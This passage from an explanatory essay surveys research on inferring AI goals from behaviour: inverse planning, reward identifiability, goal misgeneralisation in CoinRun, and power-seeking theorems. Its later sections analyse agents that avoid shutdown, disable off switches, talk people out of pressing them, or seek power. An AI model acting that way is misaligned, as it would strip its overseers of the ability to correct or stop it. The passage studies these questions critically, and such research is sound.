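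These scores measure agreement with human observers, and no real agent controlled the dots, so the experiments can't show that anyone's predictions were correct. Baker and colleagues also assumed that the agent's beliefs match its surroundings. The maze stayed the same while people watched, so the experiments didn't test whether an inferred goal would still predict behaviour in a changed environment.

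### Agents that plan badly

The Boltzmann rule assumes that an agent knows the value of each action and occasionally picks a worse one at random. But people and machines often make mistakes because they haven't planned far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models agents that plan a little, act, and plan again.

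Their simulated agent first draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it may examine before stopping. It then searches for a way to its goal, usually exploring the most promising state next. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan it has found. It searches again when it finishes that plan or ends up somewhere the plan didn't cover.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search is a method for inferring the goal of such an agent. The program keeps many guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. After each new observation, it extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that match what the agent did. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops those with little weight and tries variations on the rest. It doesn't have to compute a complete plan for every possible goal in advance, which would be infeasible in a large puzzle.

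In one puzzle, an agent has to fetch a gem from a maze in which every door uses up a key. One agent spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, then gets stuck because it didn't collect two other keys first. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. In a small pilot, eight people judged the goals behind ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The program's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that used the Boltzmann rule.

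Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on agents that did not plan the way it assumed. In one task, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Three-quarters of the way through, the program ranked the right word first in 87 per cent of cases when the agents planned as it assumed. When the agents used a cruder estimate of how much work remained, this fell to 43 per cent, although the possible words were the same. Part of the drop may have come from these agents' more erratic behaviour. For a handful of human players, whose way of planning nobody had specified, the figure was 73 per cent.

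### Seventy routes and a vase

A vase stands on the middle square of the robot's floor. This time the observer is certain that the robot's goal is to reach the top-right corner and that it will take one of the shortest routes. The observer wants to know whether the robot will break the vase.

Every shortest route has four steps right and four steps up in some order, which gives 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 routes. To cross the vase, the robot must take two steps right and two up in its first four steps, and the same in its last four. Each half can be ordered in 6 ways, so 6 × 6 = 36 routes cross the vase. If the robot is equally likely to take any of the 70 routes, the probability that it breaks the vase is 36/70, or 51 per cent.

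Suppose the robot instead picks right or up at random at each step, until it reaches an edge and has only one way to go. Its first four steps can then go in 16 equally likely ways, and 6 of them end on the vase, a probability of 37.5 per cent. The figures differ because choosing step by step makes the outer routes more likely. For example, a robot that starts by going right four times must then go up four times, so it takes that route one time in 16 instead of one time in 70.

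Neither figure follows from the goal, and both come from standard models. A Boltzmann policy with a very large β gives 37.5 per cent. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, made the probability of a whole trajectory fall exponentially with its cost. On that model, routes of equal cost are equally likely, which gives 51 per cent. Other ways of choosing among the same 70 routes give even more extreme answers:

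| How the robot chooses a shortest route | Chance that it breaks the vase |
|---|---|
| Any of the 70 is equally likely | 51% |
| Right or up at random at each step | 37.5% |
| Tries right before up and keeps the first route it finds | 0% |
| Stays as close as possible to the straight line | 100% |

If we add a small penalty for breaking the vase, equal to a tenth of a step, a robot that always takes the best option will avoid the vase, because 34 of the shortest routes miss it. A penalty of a thousandth of a step would have the same effect. The observer can now be sure that the robot won't break the vase, but still doesn't know which of the 34 routes it will take.

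A robot that chooses low-cost routes less reliably responds much less to the new cost. Suppose it chooses among the 70 routes with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × cost). With β = 1, the new cost lowers the chance of a broken vase only from 51 to 49 per cent, while with β = 50 the chance drops below 1 per cent.

Even for the perfect robot, the small penalty works only because going around the vase takes no extra steps. If furniture made the shortest way around two steps longer, this robot would go straight over the vase unless the penalty for breaking it exceeded the penalty for two steps. Whoever sets the penalty therefore needs to know what other routes the robot has.

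### What the goal leaves open

Equally good plans multiply quickly. If the robot has to go ten squares right and ten up, it has 184,756 shortest routes. Few real tasks have a simple formula for this number, and Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) note in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* that counting the plans that reach a goal is hard in general. Their program translates a planning task into a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions.

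A penalty for breaking vases also does not protect a lamp that nobody thought to include. Such side effects can mislead an observer who is trying to infer the goal. Some psychologists have proposed that people infer an action's goal by asking which outcome the action is the most efficient way to produce. Butterfill, in *Mindreading & Joint Action*, objects that many actions are also efficient ways to produce their unintended side effects. For example, driving straight over a vase is a very efficient way to break it, even if the robot is only trying to reach the corner. He proposes that an outcome is the goal of an action if the agent's planning mechanism would plan that action when given the task of producing that outcome. This makes the planner part of the definition, but a robot sent to smash the vase could plan the same first four steps as one sent to the corner.

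The robot's beliefs and planning ability also matter. A robot that would go out of its way to avoid vases will still break one that it mistakes for a shadow. A robot that plans only three steps at a time may end up between a shelf and the vase, with no easy way back.

The order of search can depend on something as trivial as which direction a programmer listed first. A robot that tries right before up goes along the bottom edge, and an update that swapped the two would send it up the left side. It would still reach the same corner in the same number of steps, so a test that measured only deliveries would miss the change. Search order matters even more for an agent that stops at the first acceptable plan.

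### Showing the goal and showing the plan

Designers of robots that work beside people have found that making a robot's goal obvious is a separate problem from making its movements easy to anticipate. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) expresses the difference with the two sides of Bayes' rule. Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion), while predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal).

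The path people expect a robot to take can differ from the path that best shows its goal. Suppose a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. People expect it to reach straight for its target, but for much of the way a straight reach could be aimed at either object. If the hand swings wide of the wrong object, the target is clear early on, though few people would have expected that path.

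Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of such reaches by a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the straight one on a score that combined speed and accuracy, against 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants knew the goal from the start and rated how well the reach matched the one they had imagined. They rated the straight reach higher for the dot but not for HERB.

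To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical backgrounds how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle. All five knew the goal, but they described five different trajectories. One expected the robot to come in from the side because its big hand would otherwise knock over the other object. Another thought it would move one joint at a time, a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and a fourth imagined it pushing against the other object for support. As with the vase, the goal didn't determine the movement, and here even the observers disagreed about which movement was sensible.

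A plan can also match expectations and still be hard to foresee. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call a plan "explicable" if an observer finds it reasonable given the goal, and "predictable" if it leaves few ways to continue. All 70 routes across the robot's floor are reasonable, so an observer can't tell at the start which one it will take. If it begins with four steps right, only one shortest way to finish remains, so anyone who knows its goal can predict the rest of its route. But it is then in the bottom-right corner, and someone who doesn't know the goal would probably think it had already arrived. If it had begun with four steps up, both its goal and the rest of its route would have been clear.

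Sometimes knowing the goal doesn't help people much. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk along a hallway while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's movements signalled which side it would pass on than when they signalled its destination. They also found the robot more competent and less demanding, especially when it adjusted the side as they moved. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise recommends that a robot move more predictably as uncertainty increases, with simple, recognisable fallback behaviour.

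### Predicting the win without the moves

As with Stockfish and the drive to the airport, we can often predict the outcome without knowing the route. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes his fullest case for this with an example in which Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he puts most of the probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against that belief.

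The prediction works because a strong player chooses each move in response to the position, so many different games end the same way. Similarly, an observer who gives each of the robot's routes across the floor a 1 in 70 chance can still be almost certain that a competent robot will reach the corner. This is a good reason to think that a goal can support predictions even when many plans fit it.

Knowing an agent's goal helps an observer predict only the outcomes the agent is trying to bring about. Losing a bishop on the way to winning a chess game harms nobody, but if an agent breaks a vase while fetching coffee, the owner has lost a vase even if the coffee arrives. An observer may be sure that the agent will deliver the coffee and still have no better than even odds of predicting whether it will break the vase.

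Predicting the outcome is enough for safety if that outcome would be unacceptable however the system achieved it. If a highly capable system is trying to seize control of a country's power grid, its operators can decide to shut it down without knowing which weakness it will exploit. Predicting the outcome may also be enough if the system's method can't affect anything else. A program that searches for a proof in isolation and returns only a proof for another program to check can safely search in any order.

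The system's choice of plan matters when its goal is harmless but the means are dangerous, as with the coffee robot. It also matters to anyone who hopes to intervene in time, such as a guard watching for tampering. The guard has to know which actions to look for, and can't learn that from a correct prediction that the system will succeed.

An observer can still predict part of the route if every workable plan includes it. If a single doorway were the only way into the robot's corner, its use of the doorway would be as predictable as its arrival. Russell's argument about the off switch is of this kind, because the robot has to stay switched on under any plan in which it fetches the coffee itself. But disabling the switch is only one way to stay on. The robot might instead talk people out of pressing it, or deliver the coffee before anyone reaches the switch.

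## Does a goal inferred in one setting predict behaviour in another?

As Shah argued, people attribute a goal to a system to predict what it will do in new circumstances. If the office moves to another building, for example, an observer has no past trips there to learn from, but someone who knows the delivery robot's goal might still work out where it will go.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy or a record of behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Researchers often prefer this to copying the behaviour because they expect a reward function to carry over better to new environments. Like inverse planning, these methods need a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent gets from its reward function to its actions.

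Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, a basic limit that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged in 2000 when they formally introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is trivial. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. But two reward functions can also produce the same behaviour now and differ in ways that matter later.

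### Rewards that cancel out

Potential shaping changes a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. Φ is any rule that gives each state a number, with 0 for states where the task ends. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step it waits.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the lift lobby and 0 everywhere else. The robot earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the lobby and loses 10 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the visit gains the robot nothing. The same cancellation happens along every route, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. This amount is the same for every route from that state, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

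An observer can't tell from the robot's trips whether its reward function includes these extra terms. This doesn't affect predictions while γ stays at 0.9, but Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can make them wrong if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, a robot with the shaped reward function would still earn 9 for entering the lobby, but the later loss of 10 would count for only 5. It would go out of its way to visit the lobby if it lost less than 4 in other rewards by doing so, while a robot with the original reward function wouldn't.

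### Coffee, tea or water

A change in the environment can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose two robots use a vending machine whose hot-drink button delivers coffee or tea with equal chance. They can instead take a bottle of water, worth 3 to both. The coffee-only robot values coffee at 10 and tea at 0, so the button is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to it. The any-drink robot values coffee and tea at 5 each, so the button is also worth 5 to it. Both robots press the button every time.

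Watching the robots for longer doesn't help. Even if they sometimes made mistakes, following the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, each would press the button 88 per cent of the time.

Then the machine runs out of coffee, so the button always delivers tea. Pressing it is now worth 0 to the coffee-only robot, which switches to water, but still worth 5 to the any-drink robot, which keeps pressing. An observer who had attributed the wrong reward function to either robot would have predicted all its earlier choices correctly but would get this one wrong.

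A reward function can be changed by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They proved that if a new environment changes the odds of an action's results, reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new environment.

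Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it ends up one square to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal chance. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moves straight up or down. The two reward functions produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes where it steers, it goes right under the first and left under the second.

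These results describe the worst case. If the machine had shifted to only 51 per cent tea, the button would still have been worth 4.9 to the coffee-only robot, which would have kept pressing. Such a small shift would reverse the choice only if a robot had extreme values, such as 1,000 for coffee and −990 for tea. These also average 5 at even odds, but −14.9 at 51 per cent tea. An observer who can rule out such extreme values has less reason to worry about small changes, but needs a basis other than the robot's past choices for ruling them out.

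The proof also assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result. If the robots valued pressing the button for its own sake, nobody could redistribute that value between coffee and tea. But a goal such as hot coffee on desk 12 concerns results, so the problem applies to it.

### What each kind of data can settle

Skalse and colleagues study what an observer can learn about a reward function from a given kind of data by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Even with unlimited data, the observer can only identify which group the true reward function belongs to, a limit called partial identifiability. This does no harm if every reward function in the group implies the same answer to the observer's question.

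| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best, so the observer may not learn how the other actions rank |
| The policy of an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, by a judge who errs more often when they are close in value | Only the rewards for steps that are impossible in that environment |
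| The same comparisons by a judge who never errs | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are above or below zero |

An observer can learn more about the strength of a preference from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. A perfect judge who prefers coffee to tea always chooses coffee, whether the preference is strong or slight. An imperfect judge chooses tea by mistake less often when the preference is stronger, so the observer can estimate its strength from the error rate. This works only if the errors follow the formula that the observer assumes.

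Most of these data are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons may not be enough, because the size of a reward matters when results depend on chance, as in the robot's choice between the lift and the stairs.

Asking a robot about its preferences can be much more useful than watching it for predicting what it will do in a new environment. A single question about whether it prefers coffee or tea would have distinguished the coffee-only robot from the any-drink robot, provided it answered truthfully. Watching in several environments also helps. Suppose someone fills the machine so that the button delivers coffee 80 per cent of the time, and replaces the water with juice worth 6 to both robots. The button is then worth 8 to the coffee-only robot and 5 to the any-drink robot, so only the coffee-only robot presses it.

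### Unusual goals or bad planning?

In these examples, the observer knew how the robots chose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the agent's whole policy π and wants to find p and R such that p(R) = π.

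The policy doesn't rule out any reward function, because for each one, some planner turns it into that policy. A robot that brings coffee to desk 12 every day may want coffee there and plan well, or it may want to keep the desk free of coffee and plan extremely badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be combined to reproduce π, so the program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Some absurd explanations need a program that is hardly any longer. In one, the planner ignores rewards and always outputs π, so the reward function can be zero everywhere. In another, the planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate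 reward, and the reward function is much like Shah's U.

A sensible explanation of human behaviour would probably be longer, because it would have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if an observer found such an explanation, reversing both the reward function and the planner would give another of about the same length. In that second explanation, the agent wants the opposite of everything it seemed to want and always chooses as if it were trying to fail.

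An observer doesn't always need to separate an agent's goal from its mistakes to predict what it will do. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent will do in every state, so there is nothing left to predict in that environment. Reversing both the goal and the planner doesn't change the predictions in a new environment either, because minimising the negative of a score is the same as maximising the score. But the predictions differ if engineers install a better planner. A robot that wants coffee on desk 12 will keep delivering it, while a robot that wanted the desk free of coffee and planned badly will stop. Anyone predicting how an AI system will behave after such an upgrade therefore needs to separate its goal from its mistakes.

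People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from behaviour alone.

An observer's assumptions about how an agent chooses may not have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate found that someone who assumes the Boltzmann rule can get β wrong and still recover the right ranking of policies, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. An observer who needs only the best policy can find it as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An observer who assumes that the agent always acts optimally has no such margin for error. These guarantees hold only if the environment stays the same.

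### An agent that ran past the coin

Developers face the same ambiguity when they train an agent, which may end up like the delivery robot that followed the lamp. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

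Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

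To test whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall, the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet its critic, the part that estimates future reward, typically gave its highest values just before the wall, and adding a coin made no clear difference to those values. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

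The goal "it moves right" did predict what the agent would do in the new levels, so the experiment doesn't show that goals are useless for prediction. But the goal "it gets the coin" fitted the training levels equally well, and the researchers had to build new levels to tell the two apart.

Knowing exactly what training rewarded may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. During training, following either colour or shape would have earned the reward. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although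 half of them were useless.

The CoinRun agent was much more likely to go for the coin when its training was more varied, even if only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels produced an agent that went for coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), another agent learned to go for the coin through further training on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from those levels. These were all small systems playing simple games, so their error rates are weak evidence about current language models.

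### How far a known goal takes an observer

In the CoinRun experiment, the observer was unsure of the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict when the goal is known. Their observer can measure the utility the agent is trying to maximise, and knows that the agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility. The observer also has unlimited data on what follows each decision in the training environment.

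The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, which represents what causes what. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it has such a model, and that the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for the assumption that agents have world models. It proves that one can recover an approximate model of the environment from an agent's policy alone, if the agent is good enough at achieving long sequences of goals.

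A grounded model can still make almost any prediction about situations that never came up in training. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. Out of every five patients in training, two have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of them, and treatment 0 works for one. Suppose the AI must now treat patients who all take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Which treatment will it choose?

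Nothing changes for the two patients who already had high blood pressure. But the training data don't show what either treatment would do for the other three once the drug has raised theirs, so two models can fit the data perfectly and still differ about those three. If treatment 0 would work for all three and treatment 1 for none under the AI's model, then treatment 0 would work for four of the five patients and treatment 1 for two, and the AI would choose treatment 0. If the reverse holds under its model, treatment 1 would work for all five patients and treatment 0 for one, and the AI would choose treatment 1.

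The expected advantage of treatment 1, in the AI's own view, can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. In this example, the lower bound is

P₁(high, works) + P₀(high, fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

P₁(high, works) is the share of all training patients who have high blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, and P₀(high, fails) is the share who have high blood pressure and do badly on treatment 0. If the bound were above zero, the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Suppose nine in ten training patients had high blood pressure, and among those nine, treatment 1 worked for eight and treatment 0 failed for seven. The bound would be 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so the AI would choose treatment 1 whatever it believed about the tenth patient.

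Neither share can be larger than the share of patients with high blood pressure. If half of patients or fewer have it, the bound can't be above zero, however well one treatment does. More generally, the observer can rule out more when the new situation was common in training.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. Whenever it fails to rule out a decision, some world model that fits all the data would lead the agent to take that decision, so no analysis of the same data could rule out more.

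The bounds are looser when the observer knows less. The table gives the lowest advantage each treatment might have over the other in the AI's view. An observer can rule out the other treatment only if the number is above zero, and −1 means the data provide no information.

| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The second drug keeps everyone's blood pressure high | −0.4 | −0.8 |
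| The same, but the AI's model of the training environment may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90 per cent of cases where the patient does well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No second drug, but the AI treats older patients, 90 per cent of whom have high blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI knows only that something affecting blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

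The result in the last row holds for any training data. If the observer knows which part of the environment has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Data on the new patients can help if the AI has that data too. Bellot and colleagues give a bound for that case, but it isn't always tight.

Data from several environments can also narrow the bounds if the AI's model is also accurate in them. One such environment could be a trial in which doctors controlled blood pressure in some patients. Knowledge of causes can help too, such as when the observer and the AI both know that a measured factor, such as age, accounts for any misleading link between blood pressure and recovery. If the AI doesn't always maximise exactly, the observer needs a larger margin to rule out a decision, because the AI may not respond to small differences.

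The bounds allow for every model that fits the data, including very strange ones. An observer might reasonably expect the treatments to work on the other three patients much as they did on the first two, and bet on treatment 1. That may be a good bet, but it relies on an assumption about how the AI generalises that the training data can't confirm.

Some of an agent's beliefs are even harder to infer. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the medical AI believes a patient would have done just as well if they had belonged to another social group. Bellot and colleagues show that the AI's behaviour is always compatible both with the belief that group membership makes no difference and with the belief that it makes a large difference. The observer therefore cannot conclude from behaviour alone that the AI means to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

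With most real AI systems, the observer doesn't know the goal either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the goals and beliefs of AI agents are both often uncertain. Observers therefore face the same problem as with the robot that always took the stairs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) questions whether even the usual models of noisy choice fit agents built on language models. The paper therefore also examines the agent's internals, and evaluates its actions against both the facts and what the agent appears to believe.

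## Do most goals lead to the same intermediate steps?

An observer who can't identify an agent's goal may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. Nobody could tell the coffee-only robot from the any-drink robot by watching them press the button. But both need to have a charged battery and stay switched on to get a drink from the vending machine. If almost every goal requires the same intermediate steps, an observer can expect those steps without knowing the goal.

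Omohundro (2008) made an early case for this in *The basic AI drives*, arguing that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if their goals looked harmless. He called these tendencies drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

The best-known version of this claim comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources. An agent can pursue these goals without feeling any urge to do so. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid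 trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals.

The claim matters for prediction because Bostrom also holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, an observer can't infer a system's goal from its intelligence. The observer might still know the goal if the designers succeeded in giving the system the one they intended, or if engineers copied the system from a human mind and it shares that person's motives. Otherwise, the observer has only convergent goals to base predictions on. Bostrom expects such predictions to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He also allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own final goals to convince trading partners that it will keep its promises.

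Bostrom did not define "a wide range" or "likely". Later authors defined these terms precisely enough to prove results about them, and reached different conclusions.

### Counting rearranged rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

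POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can earn from s onwards by acting optimally for the reward function R, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over many possible reward functions, so a state has a lot of power if an agent there could earn high reward under many of them. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

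Suppose the delivery robot stands in a corridor. It can switch itself off for good, or it can enter an office and settle permanently at the desk or the window. Each of these three final states has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the robot switches itself off, its reward averages 1/2. If it enters the office, it can pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so the office has more power than the off state.

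This result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If most of them reward being off, being off has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most reward functions" without guessing which goals are likely. They take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. One option is better for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour that option as favour the other.

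For example, let the rewards be 5 for being off, 3 for the desk and 1 for the window. These numbers can be arranged in six ways, and a robot that maximises its long-run reward always chooses the option worth 5. That option is being off in two arrangements, and the desk or the window in the other four. Any three different rewards give the same count. If the office had nine places to settle, only one arrangement in ten would lead the robot to switch off.

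Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future won't settle permanently in any given state. Such models often represent shutdown as a single state the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the usual score.

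The result depends on the robot caring about an unlimited future. A robot that cares only about its next step compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the office doorway, and each is higher in half of the arrangements. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli relax this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

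Even for optimal agents, the option that gives more power isn't always the one that more goals favour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent choosing between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3, where the more powerful state is the better choice for only a third of reward functions. The same numbers could arise in a building where a hall leads to three rooms and a side door is a shorter way to two of them. If only the rooms carry rewards, a robot that even slightly prefers earlier rewards will use the hall only when the room with the highest reward is the one the side door doesn't reach.

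### What the count leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorem can serve as a forecast. An agent acts on the reward function it has, not on rearrangements of it. A robot whose highest reward is for being off will switch itself off. The four rearrangements of its rewards that would have kept it running matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them.

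Thorstad argues that this is often implausible for agents that learn their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the ways to assign the numbers, up from half, but he is no more likely to commit one.

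The vase on the robot's floor shows the same gap. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it closes off options. But the robot rewarded only for reaching the corner would lose no reward by breaking the vase, so whether it did depended on how it chose its route. Rearranging its reward function produces many others in which the vase does affect the reward, and the count describes how robots with those reward functions behave.

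Another of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move among many harmless states there, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 20 states and the waking world has nine places to settle. The highest reward is then in Dreamland in 20 of every 29 arrangements of rewards, so most reward functions favour going there. If this count is a good guide to what agents will do, engineers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states, which also produced the result about shutdown.

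Thorstad also thinks that the theorem uses the wrong notion of power. Arguments for an AI catastrophe require agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that the theorem assumes almost nothing about designers, whereas forecasters want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

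Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that their count weights every arrangement equally, though some may be more likely to arise, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they added that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't make harmful power-seeking optimal.

The CoinRun agent is some evidence for both sides. It learned to move right instead of pursuing the coin, but what it learned wasn't a random rearrangement of its rewards. A forecaster could have included moving right in a short list of likely behaviors by asking what coincided with reward in training. The count is more useful to someone who knows an agent's environment but nothing about how it got its goal.

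### Even odds between any two acts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a forecaster can predict from that sort of ignorance. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires he draws at random. He gives each possible world a score that is higher when the world satisfies her desires better. Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected score, and that its actual score is equally likely to be above or below that by any given amount. He also assumes that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others.

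On these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse in any one-off decision, whatever A and B are. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world valued above the average is valued equally far below it, and vice versa. Switching to the mirror image reverses her preference between any two acts. For example, a robot that wants coffee on desk 12 prefers to cut its off switch if that makes the coffee more likely to arrive. A robot with the mirror-image desires wants desk 12 to stay free of coffee, so it prefers to leave the switch alone.

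Gallow also proves that when Sia has n acts to choose from, the chance that she chooses any given act, A, is at least 1/2^(n−1). She prefers A to each rival with probability 1/2. If she prefers A to one rival, she probably ranks A fairly high, so the chance that she also prefers it to the next is at least 1/2. Each of three acts therefore has a chance of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 25 per cent, and each of four has at least 12.5 per cent. With eleven acts, the minimum is below a tenth of a per cent, which is small enough that a forecaster could usually ignore it.

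This minimum holds only in what Gallow calls "grand world" decisions, where no two acts can lead to the same world. A description of a world then has to include what Sia did to bring it about. Gallow thinks real decisions are like this. For instance, if Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may not want to stop calculating to put humanity's atoms to other uses.

Above the minimum, some acts are more likely than others, and Gallow finds three biases:

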